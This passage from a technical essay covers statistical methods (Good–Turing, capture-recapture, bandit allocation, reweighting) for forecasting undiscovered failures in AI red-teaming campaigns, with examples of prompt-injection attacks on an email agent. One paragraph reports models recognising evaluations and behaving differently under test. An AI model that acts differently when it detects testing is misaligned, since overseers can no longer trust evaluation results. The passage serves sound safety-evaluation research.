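even if one test can expose several at once. With five violations that each have a 1% chance per test, it takes 459 tests to bring this number below 0.05. Chi and colleagues add that someone who only wants to find violations can search for them directly. Random testing answers a different question, about what further random testing would find.

The reserved part of the budget can also show how much the free search missed. Suppose testers search freely for 800 attempts and reserve 200, and the reserved attempts include 20 failures. Four of these failures belong to three types that the free search missed, one seen twice and two seen once. The estimated chance that another attempt from the generator reveals a type missing from the free search is 4/200, or 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 5%. For a type missing from both parts, only the two types seen once count,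 so the estimate is 2/200, or 1%. The two groups must not see each other's results until both have finished. If the searchers copied failures from the reserved log, the free search would appear to have missed fewer types than it did.

The main drawback is that the forecast must extrapolate further from a smaller sample. The horizon is now measured from 200 attempts, so a forecast for the next 1,000 has a horizon of 5 instead of 1. Automation makes a larger sample easy to generate, but someone still has to judge the responses and sort the failures. The forecast also covers only the attempts the generator can produce, in the proportions it produces them. Chi and colleagues used a uniform distribution in their experiments and note that they did not measure it in deployment.

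### One stream per strategy

A forecast based only on the reserved sample ignores most of what the free search reveals about the system, but partial exchangeability lets the forecaster use some of it. The forecaster groups the attempts by attack strategy and judges them exchangeable within each group, but not necessarily across groups. *Multivariate Species Sampling Models* (Franzolini, Lijoi and colleagues, 2025) describes the data as an array with one row per group. Shuffling results within a row leaves their joint probability unchanged, but moving results between rows may change it.

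De Finetti's theorem extends to this case. If every row could continue forever, the results behave as if someone had drawn one distribution for each strategy from a joint prior, and then made independent draws from each distribution. For passes and failures, let $r_j$ be the failure rate under strategy $j$. The probability of particular records with $k_j$ failures in $n_j$ attempts is

$$\int \prod_{j=1}^{J} r_j^{k_j}(1-r_j)^{n_j-k_j}\,d\pi(r_1,\dots,r_J).$$

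The joint prior $\pi$ determines how much the results of one strategy affect the forecast for another. If the rates are independent under $\pi$, a thousand attempts with one strategy leave the forecasts for all the others unchanged. If the rates are equal with certainty under $\pi$, all attempts are exchangeable in the ordinary sense, regardless of strategy.

### When the forecaster can ignore the tester's choices

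We can picture each strategy's results as a list written in advance. An adaptive tester chooses only which list to read from next. A tester who finds no failures with forged calendar invitations may switch to attachments, but switching doesn't change the entries in either list.

Bayes' rule gives the precise condition. Let $a_t$ be the strategy used on attempt $t$ and $x_t$ the result. Given the failure rates $r$, the probability of the whole log is

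$$\prod_t c(a_t\mid \text{log before } t)\;\times\;\prod_t p(x_t\mid a_t, r),$$

where $c$ is the probability that the tester chooses that strategy. If the choice depends only on the recorded log, perhaps with the help of a coin toss, the first product doesn't contain $r$. It is the same for every value of the rates, so it cancels when the forecaster calculates the posterior.

Unrecorded information violates this condition. A tester might try five attachment tricks off the record and log only attempts with the one that worked. The choice of trick is then evidence about the failure rate, so the first product no longer cancels. The argument also applies only to Bayesian forecasts. A Good–Turing estimate for one stream will tend to be too low if the tester abandons the stream during a lull.

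The model must also take the strategy into account, because the pooled sequence is still not exchangeable. Suppose the system fails on 10% of invitations and 50% of attachments, and the tester sends invitations until the first failure and attachments from then on. Without the strategy labels, the results follow the earlier prediction rule that moved from 10% to 50% after the first failure, so "fail, pass" has a probability of 5% and "pass, fail" has a probability of 9%. Within each stream, however, the attempts are independent and fail at a constant rate.

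### A forecast for a declared allocation

Suppose the testers in the running example used these two strategies, and that no failure type appeared under both.

| | Invitations | Attachments |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 800 | 200 |
| Failures | 80 | 20 |
| Failure types | 17 | 13 |
| Singletons | 5 | 9 |
| Singletons / attempts | 0.6% | 4.5% |
| θ of the fitted Dirichlet process | 6.3 | 15.0 |

The system fails equally often under both strategies, but attachments are about seven times as likely to reveal a new type of failure. A forecast for the next 1,000 attempts therefore depends on how testers divide them between the strategies. The next table shows the sum of the forecasts from the two Dirichlet processes, assuming that the failure rate stays near 10%. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the number of failures but not about the fitted values of θ.

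| Next 1,000 attempts | Expected new types | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All invitations | 5 | 1 to 10 |
| 800 invitations, 200 attachments | 11 | 5 to 18 |
| 500 of each | 16 | 8 to 25 |
| All attachments | 20 | 11 to 30 |

Fitting a single Dirichlet process to the pooled log gives a forecast of 9 new types in every row. If the testers have not settled on an allocation, the forecaster can simulate their choices of strategy along with the results, but only if they will follow a written rule rather than hunches.

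Splitting the log leaves each forecast with less data. In the last row, the attachment stream has only 20 failures and a horizon of 5. A Pitman–Yor process with $\sigma=0.4$ assigns that stream's log 85% of the probability that the Dirichlet process does, but it forecasts 27 new types instead of 20. Narrower strategies make exchangeability within each stream more believable, but they leave even less data for each forecast.

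Adding the two forecasts also assumes that the strategies will never reveal the same type. If they can, the total is too high. Franzolini and colleagues study models that allow for shared types, including the hierarchical Dirichlet process, in which every strategy draws its types from a common pool. The chance of a new type then depends on the counts from all the strategies and on which strategy comes next. This chance rarely has a simple formula, so forecasters usually have to estimate it by simulation.

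### Strategies nobody has tried

Suppose the testers next plan to forge replies in existing email threads, which none of them has tried. The log then contains no direct evidence about this strategy. If the prior treats the strategies as independent, the forecast for forged replies comes from the prior alone.

A hierarchical model can transfer information from the other streams, but how much depends on how much we assume the strategies share. Under the hierarchical Dirichlet process, before any testing, two failures found with different strategies are of the same type with probability $1/(1+\alpha_0)$. If $\alpha_0$ is very large, the strategies share almost nothing, and the existing log is nearly irrelevant to the new strategy. Franzolini and colleagues prove that, for every model in the class they study, information passes between groups only through the types they share.

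Testers who have tried many strategies can estimate $\alpha_0$ from the overlap between them. The estimate applies to a new strategy only if it resembles a random addition to the ones already tried. Testers often pick a strategy because it differs from all the earlier ones, so the estimate may not hold. They can get direct evidence by running a small pilot with the new strategy before forecasting.

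### Choosing the most promising stream

Testers with several strategies must also decide which to use next. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012), in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, analyse this decision for electricity grids. A grid operator may have only minutes to find as many distinct dangerous contingencies as possible among more than 100,000. Several random generators, called experts, suggest contingencies to simulate, and each draws independently from its own fixed distribution.

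Their algorithm, Good-UCB, works as follows:

1. Request one draw from each expert.
2. For each expert, count the interesting items that it has drawn exactly once and no other expert has drawn. Divide by $n_i$, the number of draws from that expert.
3. Add a bonus of $C\sqrt{\ln(4t)/n_i}$, where $t$ is the number of the current request.
4. Request the next draw from the expert with the highest total, and return to step 2.

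The second step is a Good–Turing estimate of the discovery probability, to which the algorithm adds a bonus so that it doesn't drop an expert after a few unlucky draws. Bubeck and colleagues set $C=1/2$ in their main simulations. In the running example, invitations then score 0.006 + 0.051 = 0.057 and attachments score 0.045 + 0.102 = 0.147, so the next attempt should use an attachment. Most of each score comes from the bonus, so the algorithm would mainly even out the number of attempts. Bubeck and colleagues suggest a smaller $C$ when little remains to be found.

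Their guarantees assume that no interesting item is available from two experts. An oracle who knew every expert's true discovery probability would then do best, on average, by always picking the highest. After $t$ requests to $K$ experts, the expected number of items found by Good-UCB falls short of the oracle's by at most

$$17\sqrt{Kt\ln t}+20\sqrt{Kt}+K+K\ln(t/K).$$

For two strategies and 1,000 attempts, the bound is about 2,900 items. This is more than the number of attempts, so the bound is useful only for much longer campaigns. It also keeps growing with $t$, while the real shortfall eventually disappears because an opportunity missed now is still available later.

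Bubeck and colleagues therefore also study how long it takes to reduce every expert's discovery probability to a chosen level. If the experts all have the same, very large number of items and each draws uniformly from its own, Good-UCB is asymptotically as fast as the oracle. One of their simulations has seven experts, and the share of interesting items halves from each expert to the next, from 51.2% to 0.8%. By their formulas, Good-UCB needs half as many requests as taking the experts in turn to reach the point where undiscovered interesting items make up no more than 0.8% of any expert's items.

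*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier, 2011) had already shown that, in the same limit, the best fixed allocation finds items as fast as the best adaptive policy. Adapting helps because nobody knows the best allocation at the start.

Different attacks often trigger the same failure. When they do, always choosing the attack most likely to find a new failure may be a mistake. The 2012 paper gives a counterexample with three experts. Expert 1 always draws item 1. Expert 2 draws item 1 or item 2 with probability 2/5 each, and otherwise nothing of interest. Expert 3 does the same with items 1 and 3. With two requests, the greedy oracle, which always picks the expert with the highest discovery probability, starts with expert 1 and finds 1.4 items on average. Using experts 2 and 3 finds 1.44. Good-UCB still beat taking the experts in turn in a simulation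 that violated all the assumptions.

Bayesian versions can handle shared types through the prior. *Nonparametric Bayesian multi-armed bandits for single cell experiment design* (2019) addresses which organ or tissue to sample next to find new cell types. It combines a hierarchical Pitman–Yor prior with Thompson sampling, which draws one set of discovery probabilities from the posterior and picks the best source under that draw. Franzolini and colleagues compare several such priors for discovering species across multiple sites.

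Good-UCB and Thompson sampling both choose streams based on recorded results, so a Bayesian forecaster who models the streams separately can ignore the choices. However, unpromising streams receive few attempts, so their forecasts are imprecise.

### Leaving out a window

The designs so far don't account for influence between attempts within a stream. Testers who follow each success with variations on it create runs of the same failure type, which can make Good–Turing estimates badly wrong. *Next-token functional estimation* (Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady, 2026) explains that Good–Turing compares each observation with the rest of the log, including its neighbours in the run. The observation therefore counts as already seen, even if its failure type appears nowhere outside that run.

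Their example uses types drawn at random from an enormous list, each repeated between 2 and $\ell$ times in a row. Only the first and last runs in the log can be cut short, so there are at most two singletons, and the Good–Turing estimate is at most $2/n$. The next observation is new only if it starts a new run, and the chance of that is close to $2/(\ell+2)$. For $\ell=4$ this chance is one in three, while the estimate goes to zero as the log grows.

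Their remedy is to remove a window of $\tau$ observations, made up of the one being checked and the $\tau-1$ after it. For example, a campaign might find seven failures of types a, a, b, b, b, c, c, in that order. With $\tau=1$, which is ordinary Good–Turing, every failure has a match among those left, so the estimate is zero. With $\tau=3$, removing the first a also removes the second, so the first has no match. The second a still matches the first, because the window doesn't extend backwards. Only the first failure in each run therefore lacks a match, and the estimate is 3/7.

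This would correct one of the distortions described earlier, in which testers reduced the estimate from 1.4% to zero by repeating each of the 14 singletons once. If each repeat came immediately after the original, a window of two would restore the estimate to 14/1,014, or 1.4%.

Nakul and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most of order $T/n$, where $T$ is roughly the number of attempts over which dependence lasts. No method can achieve a better rate for all sequences of a standard kind. Dependence therefore reduces the effective size of the log by a factor of about $T$. But the constants in the bound are large, so for 1,000 attempts, if attempts at least five apart are independent, it allows a typical error of 60 percentage points.

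In the simulations, the method did much better than this bound suggests. As the sequences grew from 1,000 to 40,000 observations, the new estimator's error shrank, while the Good–Turing error hardly changed. For the repeated runs, any window at least as long as the longest run worked about equally well. For another process, in which the current type persisted for a random time, the window had to be several times the typical duration of the dependence. Testers rarely know that duration, but they can calculate the estimate for several windows and see where it levels off.

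The proof requires the sequence to be stationary, meaning that any stretch of a given length has the same probability distribution wherever it begins. New discoveries may still become rarer in a stationary sequence, because the list of known types grows. But the testers' habits can't change, so an attacker who keeps improving violates the requirement, since attempts 901 to 1,000 are more dangerous than attempts 1 to 100. The window removes the influence of nearby attempts, but the attacker's early, less skilful attempts still dilute the estimate.

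The method also estimates only the chance that the next attempt reveals a new type. Forecasting a block of 1,000 attempts would need a model of how the runs arise.

### Rules that are exchangeable only in the limit

A forecaster can instead give up exact exchangeability and choose a prediction rule under which the order of observations matters less and less. Berti and colleagues proposed a condition that leads to such rules, which they call being conditionally identically distributed: given the record so far, all future observations have the same predictive distribution. They note that a sequence is exchangeable exactly when it is both conditionally identically distributed and stationary, so these rules drop only stationarity.

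The condition is that the current prediction must equal the average of the possible next predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives the next attempt a 10% chance of failing, and updates by taking 90% of the old prediction and 10% of the new result, with a failure counted as 1 and a pass as 0. The prediction becomes 19% after a failure and 9% after a pass. Since 0.1 × 19% + 0.9 × 9% = 10%, the rule meets the condition. Recent results have more influence, so "fail, pass" leads to 17.1% and "pass, fail" to 18.1%.

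Berti and colleagues explain that the later part of such a sequence is nearly exchangeable and that the predictions converge to the long-run frequencies. As with exchangeable sequences, the guarantee holds only under the forecaster's own probabilities.

Even simple rules of this kind can imply strong beliefs. If each new result always has a weight of 10%, the predictions can settle only near 0 or 1, because anywhere else the next result will move them. The forecaster is therefore certain that the system will eventually either always fail or never fail. If the rule is applied to failure types with a weight of 2%, the probability of a new type after $n$ failures is $0.98^n$. After 100 failures this is 13%, close to the probability under the fitted Dirichlet process in the running example. But the rule predicts only 5.8 new types in the next 100 failures, compared with 9.0 under the Dirichlet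 process, and fewer than one in all the failures after that.

A weight that shrinks as the log grows avoids this extreme. The Dirichlet process gives result number $n+1$ a weight of $1/(\theta+n+1)$, which shrinks at exactly the rate that makes order irrelevant. Weights that shrink more slowly favour recent results. Fortini and Petrone show that some fast prediction algorithms, which update after each observation, can be read as Bayesian rules under which observations are exchangeable only in the limit.

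Such a rule suits a campaign in which the testers' methods drift at first and then settle, as long as the forecaster can't predict which way they will drift. It still doesn't suit testers whom the forecaster expects to improve. Testers can keep a generator fixed or record which strategy they used, but they can't guarantee that their methods will settle.

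## Using the overlap between independent red teams

Red-team logs are hard to forecast from largely because testers react to their own results. A forecaster can avoid modelling those reactions by treating the whole team, instead of each attempt, as the unit of observation. The forecaster then keeps only the list of failure types each team found, so attempts within a team may depend on one another in any way. Suppose several teams test the same version of a system with the same brief and budget, and have no contact until they finish. If the forecaster has no reason to expect more from one team than from another, the lists are exchangeable even though the attempts behind them are not. The same can hold for repeated runs of an automated attacker that starts each run with no memory of earlier ones.

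The drawback is a much smaller sample. A campaign with thousands of attempts may have only two or three teams, so the forecast has to be based on how much their lists of failures overlap.

### Estimating the total from two lists

Suppose team A finds 20 failure types, team B finds 18, and 12 types are on both lists. Team B found 12 of A's 20 types, or 60%. If its 18 types are also 60% of all the types, the total is 30. The teams have seen 26 different types between them, so 4 would remain unseen.

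Biologists call this method capture-recapture. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive the estimate from a two-by-two table:

| | Found by B | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 12 | 8 |
| Missed by A | 6 | $u$ |

If A finding a type makes B neither more nor less likely to find it, the odds ratio $12u/(8\times 6)$ should be close to 1, and setting it to 1 gives $u=4$. In general, if the two lists contain $n_A$ and $n_B$ types, with $n_{AB}$ on both, the estimated total is $n_A n_B/n_{AB}$.

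This formula is biased in small samples and has no answer if the lists don't overlap. Chapman's correction deals with both problems:

$$\frac{(n_A+1)(n_B+1)}{n_{AB}+1}-1=\frac{21\times 19}{13}-1=29.7.$$

The correction matters more when the overlap is small. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, gives the example of catching 41 frogs and then 62, six of them marked. The simple formula gives an estimate of 424 frogs, and Chapman's gives 377.

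The usual variance formula for Chapman's estimate gives a standard deviation of 2.8 for the two teams, so the 95% interval runs from the 26 types already seen to about 35. This interval accounts for chance variation but assumes that the odds ratio is 1.

### Why the overlap can mislead

Even teams that work in complete isolation tend to find the same types, because some types are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 70 failure types, 16 easy to find and 54 hard, and each team has an 85% chance of finding each easy type and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each list then has 19 types and the overlap is 12.1, almost exactly as in the earlier example. The estimated total is again about 30, which implies that the teams missed 4 types, but they actually missed 44.

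When teams are exchangeable, differences in how hard failure types are to find can only make the estimate too low. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument that underlies the Chao estimate, 4 is therefore an approximate lower bound on the number of unseen types. Shared habits also make the estimate too low. If both teams start from the same published list of jailbreaks, both will find the failures that the list exposes and miss the rest.

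A forecaster can show how much this matters by varying the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 implies 8 unseen types, and an odds ratio of 5 implies 20. In the system with 70 types, the odds ratio is about 11. A forecaster can't estimate the odds ratio from two lists alone, because calculating it requires the number of types that both teams missed. Any estimate of the total has the same identifiability problem. A third team lets the forecaster estimate dependence between pairs of teams, but only by assuming that there is no further interaction among all three.

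When teams divide up the work, their findings overlap too little, which makes the estimate too high. This can happen even if nobody planned the division. According to *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026), bug bounties, penetration tests (hired attacks on a system) and a company's own engineers each tend to find certain classes of vulnerability more than others. An estimate based on the overlap between a bounty's list and the engineers' list may therefore include many unseen types that don't exist.

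Errors in matching the lists can push the estimate either way:

| Lists | A | B | Shared | Estimated total | Estimated unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 20 | 18 | 12 | 30 | 4 |
| Three real matches overlooked | 20 | 18 | 9 | 40 | 11 |
| Three pairs of different types wrongly matched | 20 | 18 | 15 | 24 | 1 |
| Seven false alarms removed from the recorded lists | 16 | 15 | 12 | 20 | 1 |

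Overlooking a quarter of the matches nearly triples the estimated number of unseen types, so the rule for merging duplicates matters at least as much here as within one log. Matching errors can also hide dependence between the teams, because overlooked matches lower the overlap while habits the teams share raise it. The last row shows the estimate if four of the types only A found and three of the types only B found were not real failures.

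### From software inspection to security flaws

Software engineers first used the method to control the testing process, and Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs introduced it to software inspections in 1992. Before a review meeting, several inspectors separately read the same requirements or design document, and the overlap between their lists of faults gave an estimate of how many they had all missed. As El-Emam and Laitenberger point out, nobody knew the true number of faults in those documents, so the early studies could not show whether the estimates were right.

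A year later, Vander Wiel and Votta simulated reviews in which some faults were harder to find than others. Geer passes on their advice to sort the faults into groups of similar difficulty and make a separate estimate for each. In the system with 70 types, this would give the correct totals on average, 16 easy types and 54 hard ones. But the estimate for each group needs some faults that more than one reviewer found, and the two teams have a 58% chance of finding no hard type in common.

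Later studies disagreed about how useful the estimates are. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two inspectors under 48 sets of conditions to test whether each of six estimators led to the right decision about reinspecting the document. Chapman's estimator did best and beat the usual practice of never reinspecting. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* concludes that no model is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates may be far too low. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, also found underestimation and proposed correcting it with a factor based on experience. These results are compatible because an estimate that is too low can still fall on the right side of a threshold for reinspection, though it is less useful to a developer who needs the actual number of unseen failures.

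By 2004, when Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reviewed the field in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, most evaluations recommended a jackknife estimator, which allows faults to differ in difficulty. With two teams, the simplest jackknife takes the number of types found and adds half the number that only one team found, which gives 26 + 7 = 33, still far from 70. The review also found that the field had plenty of evaluations but needed experience using the method in practice. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) dropped the assumption that inspectors are statistically independent.

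Geer proposed using the method on undiscovered security flaws and knew of nobody who had done so. The aim was to find out whether flaws are sparse enough that each repair makes a real difference, or so dense that one more hardly matters. Geer suggested hiring at least three independent penetration-testing teams to attack the same target, or having at least three firms analyse the same code.

Geer also describes a method for cases in which the failures found first are removed, as when a developer repairs every known failure before a second team begins. If the first team finds 20 types of failure and the second, with equal effort, finds 12 others, the second team has found 40% fewer. This suggests that each team finds 40% of the types present when it begins, and that there were originally 50. The calculation assumes that all types are equally easy to find and that the repairs introduce no new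 failures.

### When the estimate fails without warning

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested the method on AI agents in a setting where the true total was known. He used it to estimate how many of an agent's actions were missing from every log, with logs in place of teams and actions in place of failure types.

In the live study, two programs replayed recorded agent sessions, with 316 to 353 actions per run. Two kinds of activity log passed through relay programs, and Theodoro shut down both relays together for 15 to 45 seconds. A third record showed the state of the environment at the end of the run. On average, 6.8% of actions were in no log. An estimate based on the overlap between the activity logs and the end state had a 95% interval that contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, such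 as late calls. If those runs count as misses, the figure is 269 of 300, which is too low to establish the study's target of 90% coverage.

Without the end state, the interval contained the true value in only 10 of the same 277 runs, and the estimate was on average 54 actions too low. The two activity logs had lost records in the same outages, so their agreement showed little about what both had missed. Similarly, the overlap between two red teams with the same tools shows little about the failures both missed.

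In four earlier studies, Theodoro deleted records from complete logs in various ways. The table shows how often the 95% interval then contained the true count.

| Problem | With the problem | Comparison without it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records by their effect instead of an exact identifier, office tasks | 89% | 95% |
| The same, infrastructure tasks | 40% | 95% |
| Agent can act through a tool whose individual actions no log lists | 76% | 95% |
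| Losses a fifth higher for actions that the end state can't show | 19% | 95% |
| Losses in blocks of 12 consecutive actions | 56% | 95% |

Nothing in the output indicated these failures. In the fourth case, the intervals were barely wider than usual. Theodoro concludes that people have to check the assumptions by reviewing how the logs are produced, because the estimate can't be used to detect its own failure. For red teams, that means asking which teams shared tools, training or findings, and which parts of the system no team could reach.

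The closest application to red teaming is *VSAT*, a 2026 preprint by Daishiro Hirashima on language-model security audits of web applications. As Theodoro describes it, the method treats each audit "lens" as a separate capture occasion and estimates how complete the audit is. Lenses aimed at different kinds of flaw would reduce the overlap and make the audit look less complete than it is. If a single model applied every lens, its blind spots would make the audit look more complete than it is. Theodoro also mentions a project that used capture-recapture on language-model judges to count labelling errors. Its intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a plain count.

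### Predicting what one more team would find

A forecast for a third team needs weaker assumptions than an estimate of the total. Let $q_i$ be the probability that a team from the same pool finds type $i$. The expected number of new types from the $k$th team is

$$g_k=\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{k-1}.$$

This number can't rise from one team to the next. It also can't fall by a larger percentage than it did the time before, because each team leaves behind mostly the harder types, which later teams find more slowly. Together these facts give

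$$\frac{g_k^2}{g_{k-1}}\;\le\; g_{k+1}\;\le\; g_k.$$

In the example, the first team finds 19 types on average. The second adds 7 on average, since B would add 6 to A's list and A would add 8 to B's. A third team should therefore find between $7^2/19=2.6$ and 7 new types, with 2.6 expected if all types were equally easy to find. In the system with 70 types, the expected number is 4.7.

These are bounds on an average. If the actual count follows a Poisson distribution, a range that covers both extremes of that average runs from 0 to 13, before allowing for error in the 19 and the 7. The range is wide, but it has an upper limit, unlike the total number of types. To get a full predictive distribution, the forecaster can use the earlier models for attempts that reveal several types, treating each team as one attempt.

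More repetitions narrow the bounds considerably. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had five configurations of Anthropic's Claude models look for vulnerabilities in ten small JavaScript projects. Each configuration scanned each project five times with the same prompt, for a total of 250 scans. The researchers, who work for the security company Snyk, compared the results with 44 findings from Snyk's own code analyser. The models made 161 different findings that were not among these 44, counting a finding once for each configuration that made it.

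The middle column shows how often these findings recurred. The last column, calculated from the middle one, gives the number of new findings in each successive round of scans, averaged over all possible orders of the rounds.

| $n$ | Findings that appeared in exactly $n$ of five rounds | New findings in the $n$th round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 24 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 23 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 12 | 18.4 |
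| 5 | 22 | 16.0 |

The 16 in the last row is a fifth of the 80 findings that appeared only once. If the rounds are exchangeable, each of these findings is equally likely to have come from any of the five rounds, so a fifth of them should be new in the last round. By the inequality above, a sixth round should add between $16^2/18.4=13.9$ and 16 new findings on average.

The two-list estimate is too low for the same data. On average, a round has 71 findings and two rounds share 38.5, which implies a total of 131, but five rounds had already produced 161 distinct findings.

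These counts include some incorrect reports, and repetition doesn't show that a finding is true. In one project, all 25 model scans reported a database attack that was impossible because the function only printed the query. In another, all 25 reported a similar flaw that was probably real and that Snyk's analyser had missed. The counts also depend on matching findings by project, type, file and line, and Snyk (2026) notes that other matching rules would change the percentages.

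### Why identical runs can't replace different teams

Identical runs of one model are probably the easiest way to get exchangeable lists, but the resulting forecast covers only further runs of that model. A type that the model can never find has $q_i=0$ and does not affect the overlap, however many runs there are. Tal and colleagues found that when a configuration detected a reference finding at least once, it detected it in all five scans 85% of the time. But Claude Opus 4.6 High, which scored the same in every scan of the largest project, missed every path-traversal flaw (one that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder) on that project's reference list. If the runs agree completely, the estimate of unseen types is zero, even if every run misses the same types.

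In a larger comparison, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of a model and its supporting software twice each on a production codebase, and found 265 distinct security flaws after review. The most productive model, GLM-5.3, found an average of 121 per run and 160 over both runs, so 82 flaws appeared in both. Capture-recapture on those two runs gives a total of at most $121^2/82$, or about 179, which would mean GLM-5.3 missed at most about 19 flaws. The other models found 105 that it missed.

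The 24 combinations can also serve as teams. Thirty-eight flaws were each found by exactly one combination, so if a 25th were exchangeable with the others, it should add no more than about 38/24, or 1.6, new flaws on average. That assumption is doubtful, because the average number of flaws per run ranged from 11.5 to 121 and a newly released model might be stronger than all of them. The final list, which includes ordinary bugs as well as security flaws, also has 65 confirmed findings that none of these 48 runs had made, so the low figure doesn't mean that the search was nearly complete.

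Cloudflare, which runs security scans across its own software, says it doesn't rely on one model for a similar reason, which is that a single model tends to examine code the same way every time. Mixing models or hiring different firms reduces this problem, but teams chosen to be as different as possible are harder to treat as exchangeable. Organisers can get both variety and exchangeability by drawing teams at random from a varied pool of testers, tools and models. They should keep the teams apart until all have finished, and have someone match the findings without knowing which team made each one. The forecast then applies to another team drawn from the same pool, but not to an attacker with methods that nobody in the pool has.

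## From red-team attempts to harm in deployment

The forecasts so far all predict the results of more red teaming, whether by the same testers, a fixed generator or another team from the same pool. A developer deciding whether to release a system also wants to know what will happen to users. To extend a forecast to users, the developer has to judge that test attempts and later use belong to one exchangeable sequence. Tests of order within the red-team log are not enough to support this judgment, because the log can pass all of them even if its attempts have little to do with how people use the system.

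The running example's discovery probability of 1.4% applies to the next attack by the same testers. Suppose that one in 10,000 emails the deployed agent reads contains an attack, and that real attackers work like the testers. The probability that an email leads to an undiscovered failure is then 1.4 in a million. But the agent may also fail without an attack, for instance by confusing two contacts with the same name. If one email in 100 led to an undiscovered failure of this kind, the estimate would be about 7,000 times too low.

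Unlike ordinary software, AI models can also undermine this judgement by recognising a test and behaving differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as real traffic or tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real ones. OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra often reasoned about being under evaluation. According to the news site Transformer, the outside evaluator Apollo Research therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

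### A bound on the share of users affected

The judgement is easier to defend if users generate the observations. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas apply the singleton fraction to beta testing, in which early users try the software and the developer records the defects they encounter. A defect's frequency in a beta test depends on how many people reach it, whereas in fuzzing, where Böhme used the same formula, it depends on the input generator. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore read the fraction as an upper bound on the probability that the next user encounters an unseen defect.

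It is an upper bound only on average, because the nearly unbiased Good–Turing estimate errs slightly on the high side. Their simulation used 20 equally common defects:

| Observations | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the bound held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 0.59% | 89% |

With 25 observations, the true value exceeded the supposed bound in nearly half the samples. The average safety margin was 1.6 percentage points, while the earlier error formula for Good–Turing implies a typical error of about 15 percentage points. A developer who wants a limit that usually holds has to add an allowance for this error. In the running example, that would raise the estimate from 1.4% to a 95% upper limit of about 2.2%.

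Every simulated observation was also an encounter with a defect, so 29.3% is an estimate of the chance that the next encounter involves a new defect. To estimate a share of users, the developer has to divide by all users, including those who met no defect. In the running example, dividing by all users gives 1.4% instead of 14%.

The counts must also reflect how many people encountered each defect. Public bug archives usually don't show this, because most defects get only one report however many users they affect. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend automatic records such as crash reports. For an AI agent, these would miss harms that nobody notices, such as a false statement the user believes.

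They argue that the bound covers defects hidden behind other defects, since only users who get past the first can reach the second. They limit this claim to the software in its current state. A repair can expose users to defects they couldn't reach before. Suppose a known failure stops 100 of 1,000 users, and the log contains no singletons, so the estimate is zero. If a repair lets those 100 users continue and another failure then stops them all, 10% of users now meet a new defect.

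### Correcting for how people use the system

A developer who knows how people use an existing product can reweight a red-team log to match. If testers devoted a share $t_g$ of their attempts to kind of use $g$, and this kind makes up a share $d_g$ of deployment, each attempt of that kind gets a weight of $d_g/t_g$. The estimated discovery probability in deployment is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{singletons}}\frac{d_g}{t_g}.$$

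In the running example, the testers' 800 attempts with forged invitations produced five singletons, and their 200 attempts with attachments produced nine. If 98% of real attacks use invitations, the weights are 1.225 for invitations and 0.1 for attachments, and the estimate falls from 1.4% to 0.7% per attack. If 20% use invitations, the estimate rises to 3.7%.

Large weights make the estimate erratic. If testers had made only ten of the 1,000 attempts with attachments, and 80% of real attacks used them, a failure seen only once, in one of those ten attempts, would add 8 percentage points to the estimate. Reweighting corrects only the proportions of different kinds of attempt, so it assumes that a tester's forged invitation resembles a real attacker's.

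Weighting can't correct for a kind of use that nobody tested. Suppose that 5% of real attacks arrive through shared documents, which the testers never tried, and that the rest divide between invitations and attachments in the 98-to-2 ratio. The tested kinds contribute about 0.7 percentage points and shared documents could contribute from 0 to 5, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 5.7%, and nothing in the log can narrow this range. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes the same problem in forecasts of extreme risk scores, where a rare kind of input missing from the evaluation set biases the forecast downwards.

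Researchers can reweight far more precisely when they control both the distribution they sample from and the one they reweight to. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sampling from this unsafe version, and reweighting the samples to match the original model. With a red-team log, researchers can make only the cruder correction by kind of use, because nobody knows how probable each of the testers' prompts was.

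Another approach starts from an explicit distribution of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from random numbers and another model's vocabulary, then search for severe behaviour in stages. Each stage keeps the prompts that produced the most severe responses and generates variations on them. If three stages each keep a tenth of the prompts, and 30% of the next batch passes the severity threshold, the estimated probability is $0.1^3\times0.3$, or 3 in 10,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long responses. They describe these probabilities as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

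### Kinds of use with too few tests

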